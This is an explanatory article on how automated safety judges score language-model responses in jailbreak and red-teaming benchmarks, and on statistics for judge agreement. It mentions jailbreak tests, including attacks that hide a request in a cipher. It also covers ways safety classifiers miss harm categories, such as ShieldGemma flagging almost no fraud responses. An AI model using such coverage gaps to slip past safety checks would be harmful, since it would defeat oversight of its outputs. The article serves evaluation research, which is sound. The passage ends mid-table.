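# When Matching Safety Scores Hide Disagreement Between Automated Judges

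## What do automated safety judges report, and how is their agreement measured?

An automated safety judge is a program that labels an AI model's answers as harmful or harmless. Developers and outside testers use these judges to measure how often a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, complies with requests it should refuse, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. They send the model many such requests, run the judge on the answers, and publish the share labeled harmful. Readers take this share as a measure of the model's safety and compare it with the share for a rival model or an earlier version.

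Two judges can report the same share for the same model and yet have marked different answers, because a share does not show which answers a judge marked. Detecting this requires comparing the two sets of labels answer by answer. Medical statisticians have long made such comparisons for clinicians who assess the same patients, and researchers who study safety judges have borrowed their measures of agreement.

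### From prompts to a percentage

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The testers chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, including violent crime, hate and child sexual exploitation. They sent the requests to eight models, both in plain words and reworked with known jailbreak techniques. A judge then labelled each response as a violation of the benchmark's safety standard or not. A judge flags a response when it labels it a violation, and the judge's reported rate is the share of all responses it flags. Across the eight models, the reported rate was 11.08% for the plain requests and 18.65% for the jailbreaks.

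A percentage like this can represent very few responses. The plain-request rate covers 2,112 responses (264 requests to each of eight models), of which 234, or 11.08%, were flagged. For violent crime, the rate was 1.56%, or three of 192 responses. The percentage doesn't identify those three responses or show whether another judge would have flagged the same three, three others, or none.

Research papers often call the reported rate the attack success rate. Some company reports instead give the share of good outcomes. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document that accompanies a new model), Anthropic reported "high harmless response rates" on harmful requests. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

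*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines the judge more formally, as a function J that takes a prompt and its response and returns 1 if the response meets the criteria for a successful attack and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, with one response per prompt, the attack success rate is the average of these ones and zeros. The definition allows any kind of judge, from a panel of experts to a short script.

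### Kinds of judge

Experts are the natural choice to judge responses, and early studies relied on them heavily, but they are expensive. *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed about 90 jailbreak studies from May 2023 to April 2024 and found that human labelling was already only the third most common method. One team in the review paid its annotators $27.50 an hour. At that wage, three people who each spend two minutes on a response need 100 hours and $2,750 to label 1,000 responses, and the cost recurs for each new model. According to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026), the field increasingly relies on programs because modern studies produce thousands of responses across several models and attacks. Even the MLCommons benchmark could afford little human labelling. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses, and a single person labelled the remaining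 819 in the human-labelled set.

The automated judge that needs the least computation is a keyword rule, which searches a response for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry" and flags the response as harmful if it finds none. The rule gives the same result every time, but a response can lack these phrases and still contain nothing useful to a criminal. When Ran and colleagues ran one such phrase list on a set of human-labelled responses, it flagged 99% of the harmful ones, but only 58% of its flags were correct. About 58% of the responses in the set were harmful, so a rule that flagged everything would have done practically as well.

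A trained classifier is a model tuned on labelled examples for the single task of outputting a label. The HarmBench classifier, built on Meta's Llama 2, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. Other classifiers work from a general list of harms. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) used three of these: Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard. Their lists differ. ShieldGemma covers four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material), whereas WildGuard's four broad categories include privacy and misinformation.

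The third option is to give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. Mu compared the HarmBench classifier with five such judges, whose instructions differ widely. JailbreakBench uses a single overall verdict. JailbreakRadar requires the response to meet all three of its criteria. StrongReject first checks for a refusal, then has the model rate how specific and how convincing the remaining responses are. JADES breaks the harmful question into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, while JailMeter extracts the relevant passages before judging them. StrongReject and JADES produce a score between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose a threshold for flagging a response. The published threshold for JADES is 0.25.

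Testers also combine these parts. The MLCommons judge checks for refusal, decodes any text in cipher, and then gives the response two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives real help with the act. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale is enough to flag the response.

All of these judges give a yes or no, which makes them comparable but also makes them look more alike than they are. For example, a keyword rule flags a long, cheerful, useless answer to a bomb-making request, while StrongReject should not. Both would be working as designed, and they would disagree because their designers meant different things by harmful compliance.

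### Two judges and a thousand responses

Suppose that two judges, A and B, label the same 1,000 responses. Each flags 100. They flag 60 of the same responses, and each flags 40 that the other passes. A two-by-two table holds everything there is to know about how their labels match:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| **A does not flag** | c = 40 | d = 860 | 900 |
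| **Total** | 100 | 900 | N = 1,000 |

A safety report prints only the totals at the edge. The usual measures of agreement come from the four cells in the middle, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formulas for all of them:

| Measure | Question | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | What share of responses does a judge flag? | A: (a + b)/N; B: (a + c)/N | 10% each |
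| Raw agreement | On what share of responses do the labels match? | (a + d)/N | 0.92 |
| Positive agreement | What share of the two judges' flags fall on responses that both flag? | 2a/(2a + b + c) | 0.60 |
| Negative agreement | What share of their passes fall on responses that both pass? | 2d/(2d + b + c) | 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | How far does raw agreement exceed what chance would give? | (raw − chance)/(1 − chance) | 0.56 |

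Raw agreement, the figure most people would use, is high at 0.92, mostly because neither judge flagged 860 of the responses. In a test of a well-behaved model, these are mainly plain refusals, which almost any judge will pass. Raw agreement is an average of positive and negative agreement, weighted by the shares of flags and passes, which here are 0.10 and 0.90. The disagreement rate is one minus raw agreement, or 0.08.

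Positive agreement leaves out the 860 responses that neither judge flagged. The judges issued 200 flags between them, and 120 of those (60 from each judge) were on responses that both had flagged. So if one judge flagged a response, the chance that the other did too is 60%. For a reader who cares about harmful responses, this number is more informative than raw agreement, and the two can differ sharply. Vanbelle and colleagues work through a textbook case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. The obstetricians' raw agreement is lower than that of judges A and B (0.85 against 0.92), but their positive agreement is much higher (0.80 against 0.60). Abnormal traces were common in that set (one doctor marked 30% and the other 45%), so there were fewer easy negatives to raise raw agreement.

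At least one judge flagged 140 responses: 60 were flagged by both judges and 40 by each judge alone. The judges therefore differ on 80 of the 140 and both flagged only 43% of them, even though their reported rates are identical.

### Allowing for chance

Two judges with unrelated verdicts would still agree on many responses. The statistician Martin Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the example of one observer who says "No" to everything and another who says "No" to 80 subjects in 100. Their raw agreement is 80%, even though the first observer has not looked at any of the subjects. Similarly, a program that never flags anything would match judge A on 900 of the thousand responses, for a raw agreement of 0.90. Judge B, which does evaluate the responses, has a raw agreement with judge A of only 0.92.

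Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses the reported flag rates to calculate how often the two judges would agree if they flagged responses independently. If A and B each flag 10% of responses, both would flag a given response with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, and neither would flag it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so chance agreement is 0.82. Out of 1,000 responses, the judges would be expected to agree on 820 by chance and differ on 180. They actually agree on 920, which is 100 more than expected out of a possible 180, so kappa is 100/180, or 0.56. For the program that never flags, chance agreement with A is 0.90, the same as its raw agreement, so kappa is 0.

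Kappa can also be defined as one minus the ratio of observed disagreements to those expected by chance, which Vanbelle and colleagues find more intuitive. Judges A and B disagree on 80 responses, compared with 180 expected by chance, so the ratio is 0.44 and kappa is 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. There is no natural cutoff between 0 and 1 for "good enough" agreement. The two best-known scales both call 0.56 moderate, but Bland treats them only as a guide because what counts as good agreement depends on how the labels will be used. Kappa can also give counterintuitive values when harm is rare, and statisticians have proposed substitutes, including PABAK and AC1.

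Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges at a time. For larger panels, researchers mostly use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Both compare the disagreement among all pairs of judges with the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from the panel's pooled flag rate rather than each judge's own rate. Fleiss' kappa is therefore an extension of an older statistic, Scott's pi, and not of Cohen's kappa. Alpha adds a small correction for sample size. For judges A and B, whose flag rates are equal, all of these statistics come to 0.56.

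A single agreement figure for a panel can mislead if one member judges very differently from the rest. In the textbook case with the heart traces, one of the five obstetricians called 60% of the traces abnormal, while the others ranged from 30% to 45%. Fleiss' kappa is 0.44 for all five and 0.74 without the outlier. This is a good reason to publish the pairwise figures too, as Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They compared six language models as safety judges and computed alpha for the panel, Cohen's kappa for every pair, and raw agreement, which they kept because chance-corrected figures become hard to interpret when nearly all the labels are the same.

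### Agreeing and being right

Every measure so far compares one judge's verdicts with another's, not with whether a response is actually safe. The table for A and B would look the same if A were right on all 80 disputed responses, if B were right on all of them, or if both were wrong about most of the 60 they both flagged.

Researchers distinguish reliability from validity. Reliability is the extent to which different judges, or the same judge on different days, give the same response the same label. (Medical statisticians often reserve the word for a test's ability to tell patients in a given population apart, and call the rest "agreement".) Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. Chouldechova and colleagues express validity with a second function, s, an ideal judge that always applies the stated definition of harm correctly. The share of responses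 that s would flag is the true rate. Testers never have s, so they try to draw conclusions about it from J.

A panel of judges can be fairly consistent with one another and still be inaccurate. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted part of the patient's message from medical questions and had four language models from four companies judge 200 answers. They judged whether each answer dealt properly with the missing information, not whether it was harmful, but the same reasoning applies to safety judgments. The judges agreed reasonably well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65. On a sample of 50 answers, they approved between 66% and 84%, depending on the judge, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. With so few answers, and the clinicians 18 points apart, it is hard to say how far off the judges were. The kappa could not have revealed any such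 error, because it measures only the judges' agreement with one another.

Testers need labels from outside the panel to check validity, and in practice these come from people. Maple and colleagues compared their judge with human labels and published the result, which many testers do not do. The judge missed 16.4% of the responses that people had labelled as violations and flagged 37.9% of those labelled as safe. Maple and colleagues had tuned it to miss as little harm as possible, accepting more false alarms in return.

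These error rates cannot hold for the test. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses, and a larger share of harmful ones, will report a rate of at least 37.9% on any set of responses, but the published rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. So the judge must have flagged a far smaller share of safe responses in the test than in the human-labelled set. The human-labelled responses came from 15 requests, ten jailbreak techniques and twelve models, while the published rates came from 264 requests and eight models.

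## How far can two judges disagree when their reported rates are identical?

One way to check an automated judge is to run a second one and see whether the totals match. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how language models respond when users dispute their answers, reports that a second language-model judge "reproduces the aggregate pattern" of the first. An expert also labelled 320 of the responses, and on the outcome of the disputed claim the main judge and the expert reached a kappa of 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two human experts. The comparison with the expert is much stronger evidence than the matching pattern, because matching totals don't determine most of the individual labels, and the number left undetermined depends on the rate.

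### What equal rates fix

In the two-by-two table, judge A flags a + b responses and judge B flags a + c. Both totals include a, so they are equal when b = c, meaning each judge flags as many responses alone as the other does. University of Minnesota course notes on paired data give the difference between the totals as b − c, because the agreement cells cancel.

Equal rates don't determine how many flags two judges share. Two judges that each flag 100 of 1,000 responses can share all 100 flags, some of them, or none. Judges A and B shared 60. Replacing a shared flag with one flag from each judge, on different responses, leaves both reported rates at 10%.

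Accuracy scores in vision research have the same problem, because two systems can make the same number of mistakes on different images. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared which images sixteen image-recognition networks and ten people got wrong. Each answer was either right or wrong, just as a safety judge either flags or passes. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, people and networks shared barely more mistakes than expected by chance. The networks' mistakes were more alike than the people's.

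### The largest possible disagreement

Let p be the rate that both judges report, and x the share of responses that both flag. Each judge flags a share p − x that the other does not, so the disagreement rate is D = 2(p − x), which is largest when x is smallest.

If p is 50% or less, x can be zero and D can reach 2p. Above 50% some overlap is unavoidable. Two judges that each flag 600 of 1,000 responses must share at least 200 flags, because there are not 1,200 responses to go round. Each judge passes only 400, and the most they can do is pass entirely different ones, which gives a D of 80%, or 2(1 − p). One formula covers both cases:

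D ≤ 2 · min(p, 1 − p)

Geirhos and colleagues published a more general limit, stated in terms of the agreement expected by chance. It reduces to this one when the two rates are equal.

Two judges with the same reported rate can differ on most responses only if that rate is between 25% and 75%. Many safety results fall below that range. The MLCommons benchmark reported a rate of 11.08% for plain requests, so a second judge with the same rate could differ from the first on at most 22.16% of responses. For violent crime, the judge flagged three of 192 responses, so the two could differ on at most six.

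Even when the limit on D is low, two judges can disagree about every response that either one calls harmful. If each flags 10% of responses, they can differ on at most 20%. At that limit, they flag none of the same responses, but their raw agreement is still 80%.

Published rates seldom match exactly, but a small difference between them barely changes how far two judges can disagree. If one judge reports 10% and the other 11%, the disagreement rate D can be anything from 1% to 21%.

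### Kappa for judges with equal rates

Cohen's kappa is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. With equal rates the expected part is simple. If the judges flag independently, A flags a response that B passes with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse has the same probability. So:

kappa = 1 − D / (2p(1 − p))

For judges A and B, this gives the same 0.56 as before. When the rates are equal, kappa equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of labels. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of vision models, shows more generally that kappa is a rescaled covariance, and concludes that an average score and the pattern of individual errors can vary independently.

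The expression 2p(1 − p) is common in studies of paired independent votes. *RedactionBench* (2026) uses it for the chance that two people differ over whether to redact a piece of text, and notes that it peaks at one half, when p = 0.5. The proof in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), a paper on learning from people's preferences, shows why it can't go higher. If a flag is +1 and a pass is −1, the product of two labels is +1 when they match and −1 when they differ, so the disagreement rate is (1 − average product)/2. For independent judges with the same rate, the average product is the square of the average label. Because a square can't be negative, expected disagreement can't exceed one half.

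Two judges with equal rates who differ on more than half of the responses have a negative kappa, meaning they disagree more than they would if they flagged responses independently. Suppose each flags 400 of 1,000 responses. Independent judges would share about 160 flags and differ on about 480 responses. To differ on more than 500, they must share fewer than 150 flags, so each judge is less likely than usual to flag a response that the other flagged.

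A strongly negative kappa indicates that two judges systematically oppose each other, which needs an explanation. They might have incompatible definitions of harm, or one program might write 1 for "safe" where the other writes 1 for "harmful". Swapped labels turn a rate of p into 1 − p, so that mistake produces matching rates only when p is near 50%. A strongly negative value would be of great interest to someone debugging a judge, although Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, thought a negative value "likely to be of no further practical interest" (quoted in Silveira and Siqueira, 2022, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*).

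When flags are rare, kappa is only slightly below zero even if two judges never flag the same response. For judges with equal flag rates p of up to 50%, the lowest possible kappa is −p/(1 − p), which is −0.02 at a rate of 2%. Independent judges at that rate would both flag only about one response in 2,500, so a test of ordinary size can hardly distinguish them from judges that never flag the same response.

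Kappa can reach 1 only when two judges have equal reported rates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that two classifiers with very different accuracies can never reach a high kappa, however closely their errors match, and the same applies to judges with very different reported rates. If the rates differ by d, kappa is at most (1 − d)²/(1 + d²), according to a derivation in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). This limit is 0.80 for a gap of ten percentage points, but the true maximum is lower when flags are rare. For rates of 5% and 15%, it is 0.46, even if the 15% judge flags everything that the 5% judge flags. Equal rates make perfect agreement possible but do not show that the judges agree.

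### Disagreement about the flagged responses

Two judges rarely disagree on most of a test set. They are much more likely to agree on a large number of plain refusals and disagree on most of the rest, as judges A and B did.

When positive agreement falls below two thirds, the judges disagree on most of the responses that either one flagged. Suppose each judge flags three responses, and two of those are the same. Their positive agreement is exactly two thirds. Together they have flagged four responses, and they disagree on half of them, one that only A flagged and one that only B flagged.

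Positive agreement of 67% describes the same labels as a dispute over half the flagged responses, although it sounds better. The figures differ because positive agreement counts flags rather than responses. A response flagged by both judges therefore counts twice, while a disputed response counts once.

Of the responses flagged by at least one judge, the share flagged by both is the Jaccard coefficient. Vanbelle and colleagues give it as P / (2 − P), where P is positive agreement, and this holds whether or not the judges' rates are equal. Citing earlier work on fetal heart traces, they add that if the coefficient is one half or less, then once either observer has called a trace abnormal, the other is no better than a fair coin at confirming it.

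With equal rates, positive agreement is x/p, so it falls to two thirds when D reaches 2p/3. The table shows this point alongside the limits on D and kappa.

| Common rate p | Greatest possible D | D if judges are independent | Lowest possible kappa | D at which half the flagged responses are in dispute | Kappa at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 3.9% | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 20% | 18% | −0.11 | 6.7% | 0.63 |
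| 40% | 80% | 48% | −0.67 | 26.7% | 0.44 |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | −1.00 | 33.3% | 0.33 |

The top row is the most troublesome for safety testing. If two judges each flag 60 of 3,000 responses (2%) and share 40 of those flags, they disagree on 40 responses, or 1.3% of the set. Raw agreement is 98.7%, and kappa is 0.66, which one well-known scale calls "substantial" and another calls "good". Yet the judges disagree on half of the 80 responses that at least one of them flagged, which are the ones somebody might want to read, fix or report.

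### Quantity and allocation

Geographers have terms for this because they often compare two maps of the same land. Two maps can both show 30% forest but put the forest in different places. Pontius (2000) separated errors in the amount of a category from errors in its location. In *Death to Kappa*, Pontius and Millones (2011) urged their profession to stop using kappa to compare maps and instead report two simpler numbers, quantity disagreement and allocation disagreement.

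Quantity disagreement is the part of D that arises because the totals differ. Allocation disagreement is the part that remains because the items do not match as well as those totals would allow. For two labels, the formulas are:

quantity = |b − c| / N

allocation = 2 · min(b, c) / N

*QADI as a New Method and Alternative to Kappa for Accuracy Assessment* computes allocation disagreement in this way for each class of land, as twice the smaller of the class's omissions and false inclusions. The two parts add up to D. With only two labels, allocation disagreement is all what *Quantity, exchange, and shift components of difference in a square contingency table* (2014) calls exchange, in which each response that A flags and B passes is paired with another that B flags and A passes.

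A medical example shows both quantity and allocation disagreement. *Biostatistics*, a guide to two-by-two tables, gives a senior radiologist's readings of 187 suspected tumours by ordinary mammography and by tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional method. The radiologist read 65 as malignant on mammography and 119 on tomosynthesis. The readings differed on 82 tumours, with 68 read as malignant only on tomosynthesis and 14 only on mammography. Quantity disagreement, the difference between the two totals, is therefore 54 tumours (28.9%), and allocation disagreement, the remainder, is 28 (15.0%). Someone who saw only the two totals could calculate the 54 but not the 28.

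When two judges report equal rates, quantity disagreement is zero and all of D is allocation disagreement, which the rates don't measure. For judges A and B, all 80 disputed responses are allocation disagreement.

The split suits safety judges because it doesn't require treating either map, or either judge, as the truth. *Tracking cropland transitions* applied it pixel by pixel to two datasets of American land use to learn why they differed. A tester could do the same with two sets of labels. Geographers have only partly followed the 2011 paper's advice, however. In *A call to interpret disagreement components during classification assessment*, Pontius, Francis and Millones (2025) reviewed 200 articles that cited that paper. A quarter used both kappa and the new components, and another quarter used kappa without them.

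The components alone can be misleading when flags are rare, because both are shares of all responses and must then be small. If each judge flags 2% of responses, allocation disagreement cannot exceed 4%, even if the judges share no flags. Positive agreement would be zero in that case, so reporting it as well would reveal the problem.

### Why McNemar's test cannot show agreement

Testers can use McNemar's test to check whether two judges' rates really differ or differ only by chance. Dayton's *A Reinterpretation and Extension of McNemar's Test* describes it as the procedure of choice for comparing the totals of repeated yes-or-no judgments, typically from two raters.

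The test uses only the disputed responses. If the judges have the same underlying rate, A alone is as likely to flag a disputed response as B alone, so b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For the tumour readings it is (68 − 14)²/82, or 35.6, so the two methods clearly differ in how often they give a malignant reading.

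A significant result shows that the judges disagree on some items, because b and c can differ only if at least one of them is above zero. It is a mistake to read a non-significant result as agreement. For judges A and B, b and c are both 40, so the statistic is zero, but it would also be zero if they shared all their flags or none.

Silveira and Siqueira compare two pairs of raters, each of which disagrees on 36 items. In one pair the disagreements split 26 to 10, and McNemar's test gives a significant result, which a careless reader would take for disagreement. In the other they split 18 to 18, the result is not significant, and the same reader would conclude that the raters agree. The number of items on which the raters match does not affect the result. Silveira and Siqueira also worked through all 47,905 possible tables of 64 items. In about half of them, using McNemar's test to decide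 whether raters agreed led to a different conclusion from a test based on raw agreement.

A small sample can also produce a non-significant result. If judge A alone flags five responses and judge B alone flags one, the statistic is 2.67, below the threshold, even though A alone flags five times as many. A very large sample can produce a significant result even when the judges almost always agree. Suppose both judges flag the same 5,000 responses in a set of 100,000, A alone flags another 60, and B alone flags another 30. The statistic is 10, which is clearly significant, but positive agreement is 99%.

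McNemar's test works well for comparing rates, but agreement needs a separate measure. *Inter-rater agreement in the assessment of abnormal chest X-ray findings for tuberculosis* uses McNemar's test to check whether one reader finds an abnormality more often than another, and kappa to measure how far the readers agree.

### Opposite gaps that cancel

Equal totals can also hide a consistent difference in what two judges count as harmful. Suppose judge C is strict about weapons and lenient about harassment, while judge D has the opposite tendency. They label 100 responses of each kind:

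| Kind of request | Responses | C flags | D flags | Most flags they can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Harassment | 100 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 200 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

Both judges flag 25 of the 200 responses (12.5%), so McNemar's statistic on the total is zero. But they can share at most 10 of those flags, so their positive agreement is at most 40% and they disagree on at least 30 responses. In the pooled table, all of this counts as allocation disagreement because the judges' totals match. Within weapons alone, the totals differ, so at least 15 of the disputed responses count as quantity disagreement.

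Reporting flag rates by category can therefore reveal disagreement even if nobody publishes the individual labels. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that disagreement between real judges varies with the kind of harm, which suggests that this breakdown is worth having. Matching rates in every category would not prove agreement, because two judges can flag different items within a category but the same number of them, just as they can across the whole test.

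The hidden difference matters as soon as the model changes. Suppose its developer trains it to refuse every weapons request but doesn't change how it handles harassment. Judge C's reported rate falls from 12.5% to 2.5%, and judge D's from 12.5% to 10%. Two testers who had published the same figure would now disagree about how much harmful compliance had fallen, with the one using judge C reporting 80% and the one using judge D reporting 20%.

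## What have studies found when they compared safety judges response by response?

Judges C and D are invented, but two widely used classifiers, Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma, behave much like them. In September 2026, Indira Saravanan and Fraser published results from running both, along with the Allen Institute's WildGuard, on the same responses. The judges often flagged different responses, even though their overall reported rates were close enough to look like rough agreement in a safety report: 14.1% for LlamaGuard, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard.

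### Similar totals, different flags

The study is about retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents from a search system. RAG can make answers more reliable, but earlier work had found that it can also make models less safe, even when the documents are harmless. To find out why, Indira Saravanan and Fraser collected 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. They put each question to five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic that lacked it, and random harmless documents. All three judges labelled each of the 6,920 responses.

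For the main results, a response counted as unsafe if at least two judges flagged it. All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer, and random documents produced the safest behaviour. Documents that were merely on topic made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful than it was with no documents, while three of the other models stayed at or below their no-document rate.

The study gives Cohen's kappa for each pair of judges. The kappas and the reported rates together are enough to work out roughly how often each pair disagreed:

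| Pair | Gap between reported rates | Kappa | Disagreement rate (D) | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard and WildGuard | 5.5 points | 0.66 | 10% | 0.72 |
| LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma | 2.8 points | 0.47 or 0.48 | 14% | 0.56 |
| ShieldGemma and WildGuard | 2.7 points | 0.47 or 0.48 | 16% | 0.57 |

The two judges whose overall rates differ most agree best on individual responses, so a similar total would have been a poor reason to choose a second judge.

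Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had a language model check whether each answer to a harmful question was factually correct. The check did not measure safety, but its labels agreed with WildGuard's with a kappa of 0.67, about as well as LlamaGuard's did and much better than ShieldGemma's did.

They add that the trends across models and conditions stay broadly consistent whichever judge is used. That is easy to believe for differences as large as the ones in this study. Ministral-3-8B, for example, answered 90.7% of the harmful questions correctly when the documents contained the answer and 0.9% when they were random, and any of the three judges should detect a change that large. A difference of two or three points between models is less reliable, because switching judges can change the rate by as much.

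### Uneven coverage of categories

Most of the disagreement between LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma comes from the kinds of harm that each one tends to catch. The study breaks the reported rates down into twenty subcategories, of which these show the pattern best:

| Subcategory | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
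| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Terrorism | 14.2% | 29.2% | 18.5% |
| Hate speech | 15.5% | 16.5% | 25.0% |
| All twenty | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma flagged only one of the 400 responses about fraud, which is unsurprising because none of its four policies mentions fraud. LlamaGuard follows a longer list of hazards from MLCommons and flagged 59 of the same 400. On chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged more responses than LlamaGuard (132 versus 63).

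These gaps give a minimum for how often the two judges disagreed. LlamaGuard flagged 79 more cyberattack responses than ShieldGemma, so the judges disagreed on at least 79. Adding up the gaps for all twenty subcategories gives at least 663 disagreements, or 9.6% of all responses, although the overall rates differ by only 2.8 percentage points. The kappas imply that the judges disagreed on about 950 responses. Someone who saw only the subcategory rates could therefore have detected roughly 70% of the disagreements, and someone who saw only the overall rates about 20%.

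The overall rates are close partly because of the mix of questions. The researchers trimmed the benchmark to about 20 questions per subcategory. Their full set of 987 includes 304 questions about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks, so testing on it would weight the two judges' strengths quite differently.

### How close published matches come

None of these rates match exactly. There seems to be no clear published example of a study that reports both matching totals from two safety judges and how often their individual labels agree. One likely reason is that testers have little cause to look further when a second judge gives the same total as the first.

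A near match appears in *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for testing models that handle more than text. Its developers used a GPT model as the judge and checked it against WildGuard on 1,175 responses to direct harmful requests. The two agreed on 98.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.65, and WildGuard flagged only two responses that the GPT judge had passed. Those figures fit the following table:

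| | WildGuard flags | WildGuard passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT judge flags** | 19 | 18 | 37 |
| **GPT judge passes** | 2 | 1,136 | 1,138 |
| **Total** | 21 | 1,154 | 1,175 |

The reported rates are 3.1% and 1.8%, a gap of 1.4 points before rounding. The judges disagreed about 20 of the 39 responses that at least one of them flagged, even though the rates suggest excellent agreement. Real judges can therefore match the earlier example of a 2% rate, in which raw agreement is above 98% and about half of the flagged responses are in dispute.

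Judges' totals were closer in *VEILED-SH* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of self-harm. Three judges scored the same responses to 2,001 prompts as fully, partly or not at all in line with a reference policy. Across 30 pairings of a system with a policy profile, the share of responses scored as fully aligned differed between judges by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points. Two of the judges, Gemini and MiniMax, gave the same label to between 86.7% and 98.7% of responses. These ranges show that totals within a point of each other occur in practice, but not whether the pairings with the closest totals also had the most agreement on individual responses. Alignment with a policy is also not quite the same as harm.

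Two tested models can also have the same reported rate under a single judge, but the judge's labels can't be compared response by response because the models wrote different responses.

### Disagreement that also moves the rate

Two judges can disagree so much that their totals are very unlikely to match. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) studied garak, a popular open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often each succeeds. About 82% of garak's built-in judges are rules that look for particular words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models and labelled each of the about 23,000 responses twice, once with garak's own judge and once with the language model Grok-4.1 under a general set of instructions.

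They computed the disagreement rate D for each category and treated any value above 0.05 as a warning sign. D was above 0.05 in 22 of the 25 categories and above 0.50 in six. The lowest value was 0.013, for the category Continuation, and the highest was 0.97, for Misleading.

Two judges that differ on 97% of responses are systematically opposed, perhaps because they apply opposite definitions of a successful attack. Erez and colleagues describe values above 0.50 as "near-random" consistency, but that is wrong for 0.97, since judges that chose labels by flipping fair coins would still match on about half of the responses. GPT-5.2, a third judge that the researchers used as a reference, agreed with garak's rule on only 2% of the responses in this category.

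Two judges that disagree this much (D = 0.97) could still report the same rate, but under the limit on D for equal rates, both would have to flag between 48.5% and 51.5% of responses. The disputed labels would also have to split evenly. A keyword rule is unlikely to produce an even split because it tends to err in one direction, counting refusals in unfamiliar words as successful attacks. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PANDAGUARD*, found this pattern in tests of 49 models. A keyword rule gave higher rates than three language-model judges for every kind of harm, and its kappa with each of them was only about 0.1.

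The disagreement in garak is mostly one-sided, so a second judge gives a visibly different rate and the tester knows that something is wrong. That makes it easier to catch than the problem of matching totals, where the disputed labels cancel out and the second judge seems to confirm the first.

The study's most quoted figure, that scores can vary by up to 33 points either way, needs careful reading for the same reason. It comes from comparing Grok-4.1 with GPT-5.2, not from garak's own judges. For each category, the researchers calculated the share of responses on which the two models disagreed and drew an interval that far above and below the reported rate. For example, the models disagreed on 26.3% of responses to attacks that hide a request in an encoding such as a cipher, so the interval is 26.3 points either side. These intervals are useful as a limit on the possible shift. The rate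 would move that far only if every disputed label went the same way, and it would not move at all if the disputed labels split evenly.

Replacing rule-based judges with a language model does not always improve accuracy. With GPT-5.2's verdicts as the reference, Grok-4.1 was correct on 89% of responses in the 22 flagged categories, compared with 72% for garak's rule-based judges. But garak's judges did better in four categories, including Leak Replay, where they scored 88% and Grok-4.1 scored 79%. Replacing 17 of the 22 judges and keeping the other five gave the highest overall accuracy.

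### Different definitions of harm

A keyword rule and a language model look for different things, so they can be expected to disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead compared six language models, giving them identical instructions and having them judge responses from GPT-4o mini. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response: whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, gave warnings, and took account of cultural cues.

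One set of 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. Another set of 56 dealt with violence, crime and other overt harms. The results for the English responses, as Krippendorff's alpha with raw agreement in brackets, were:

| Question | Advice and decisions | Overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
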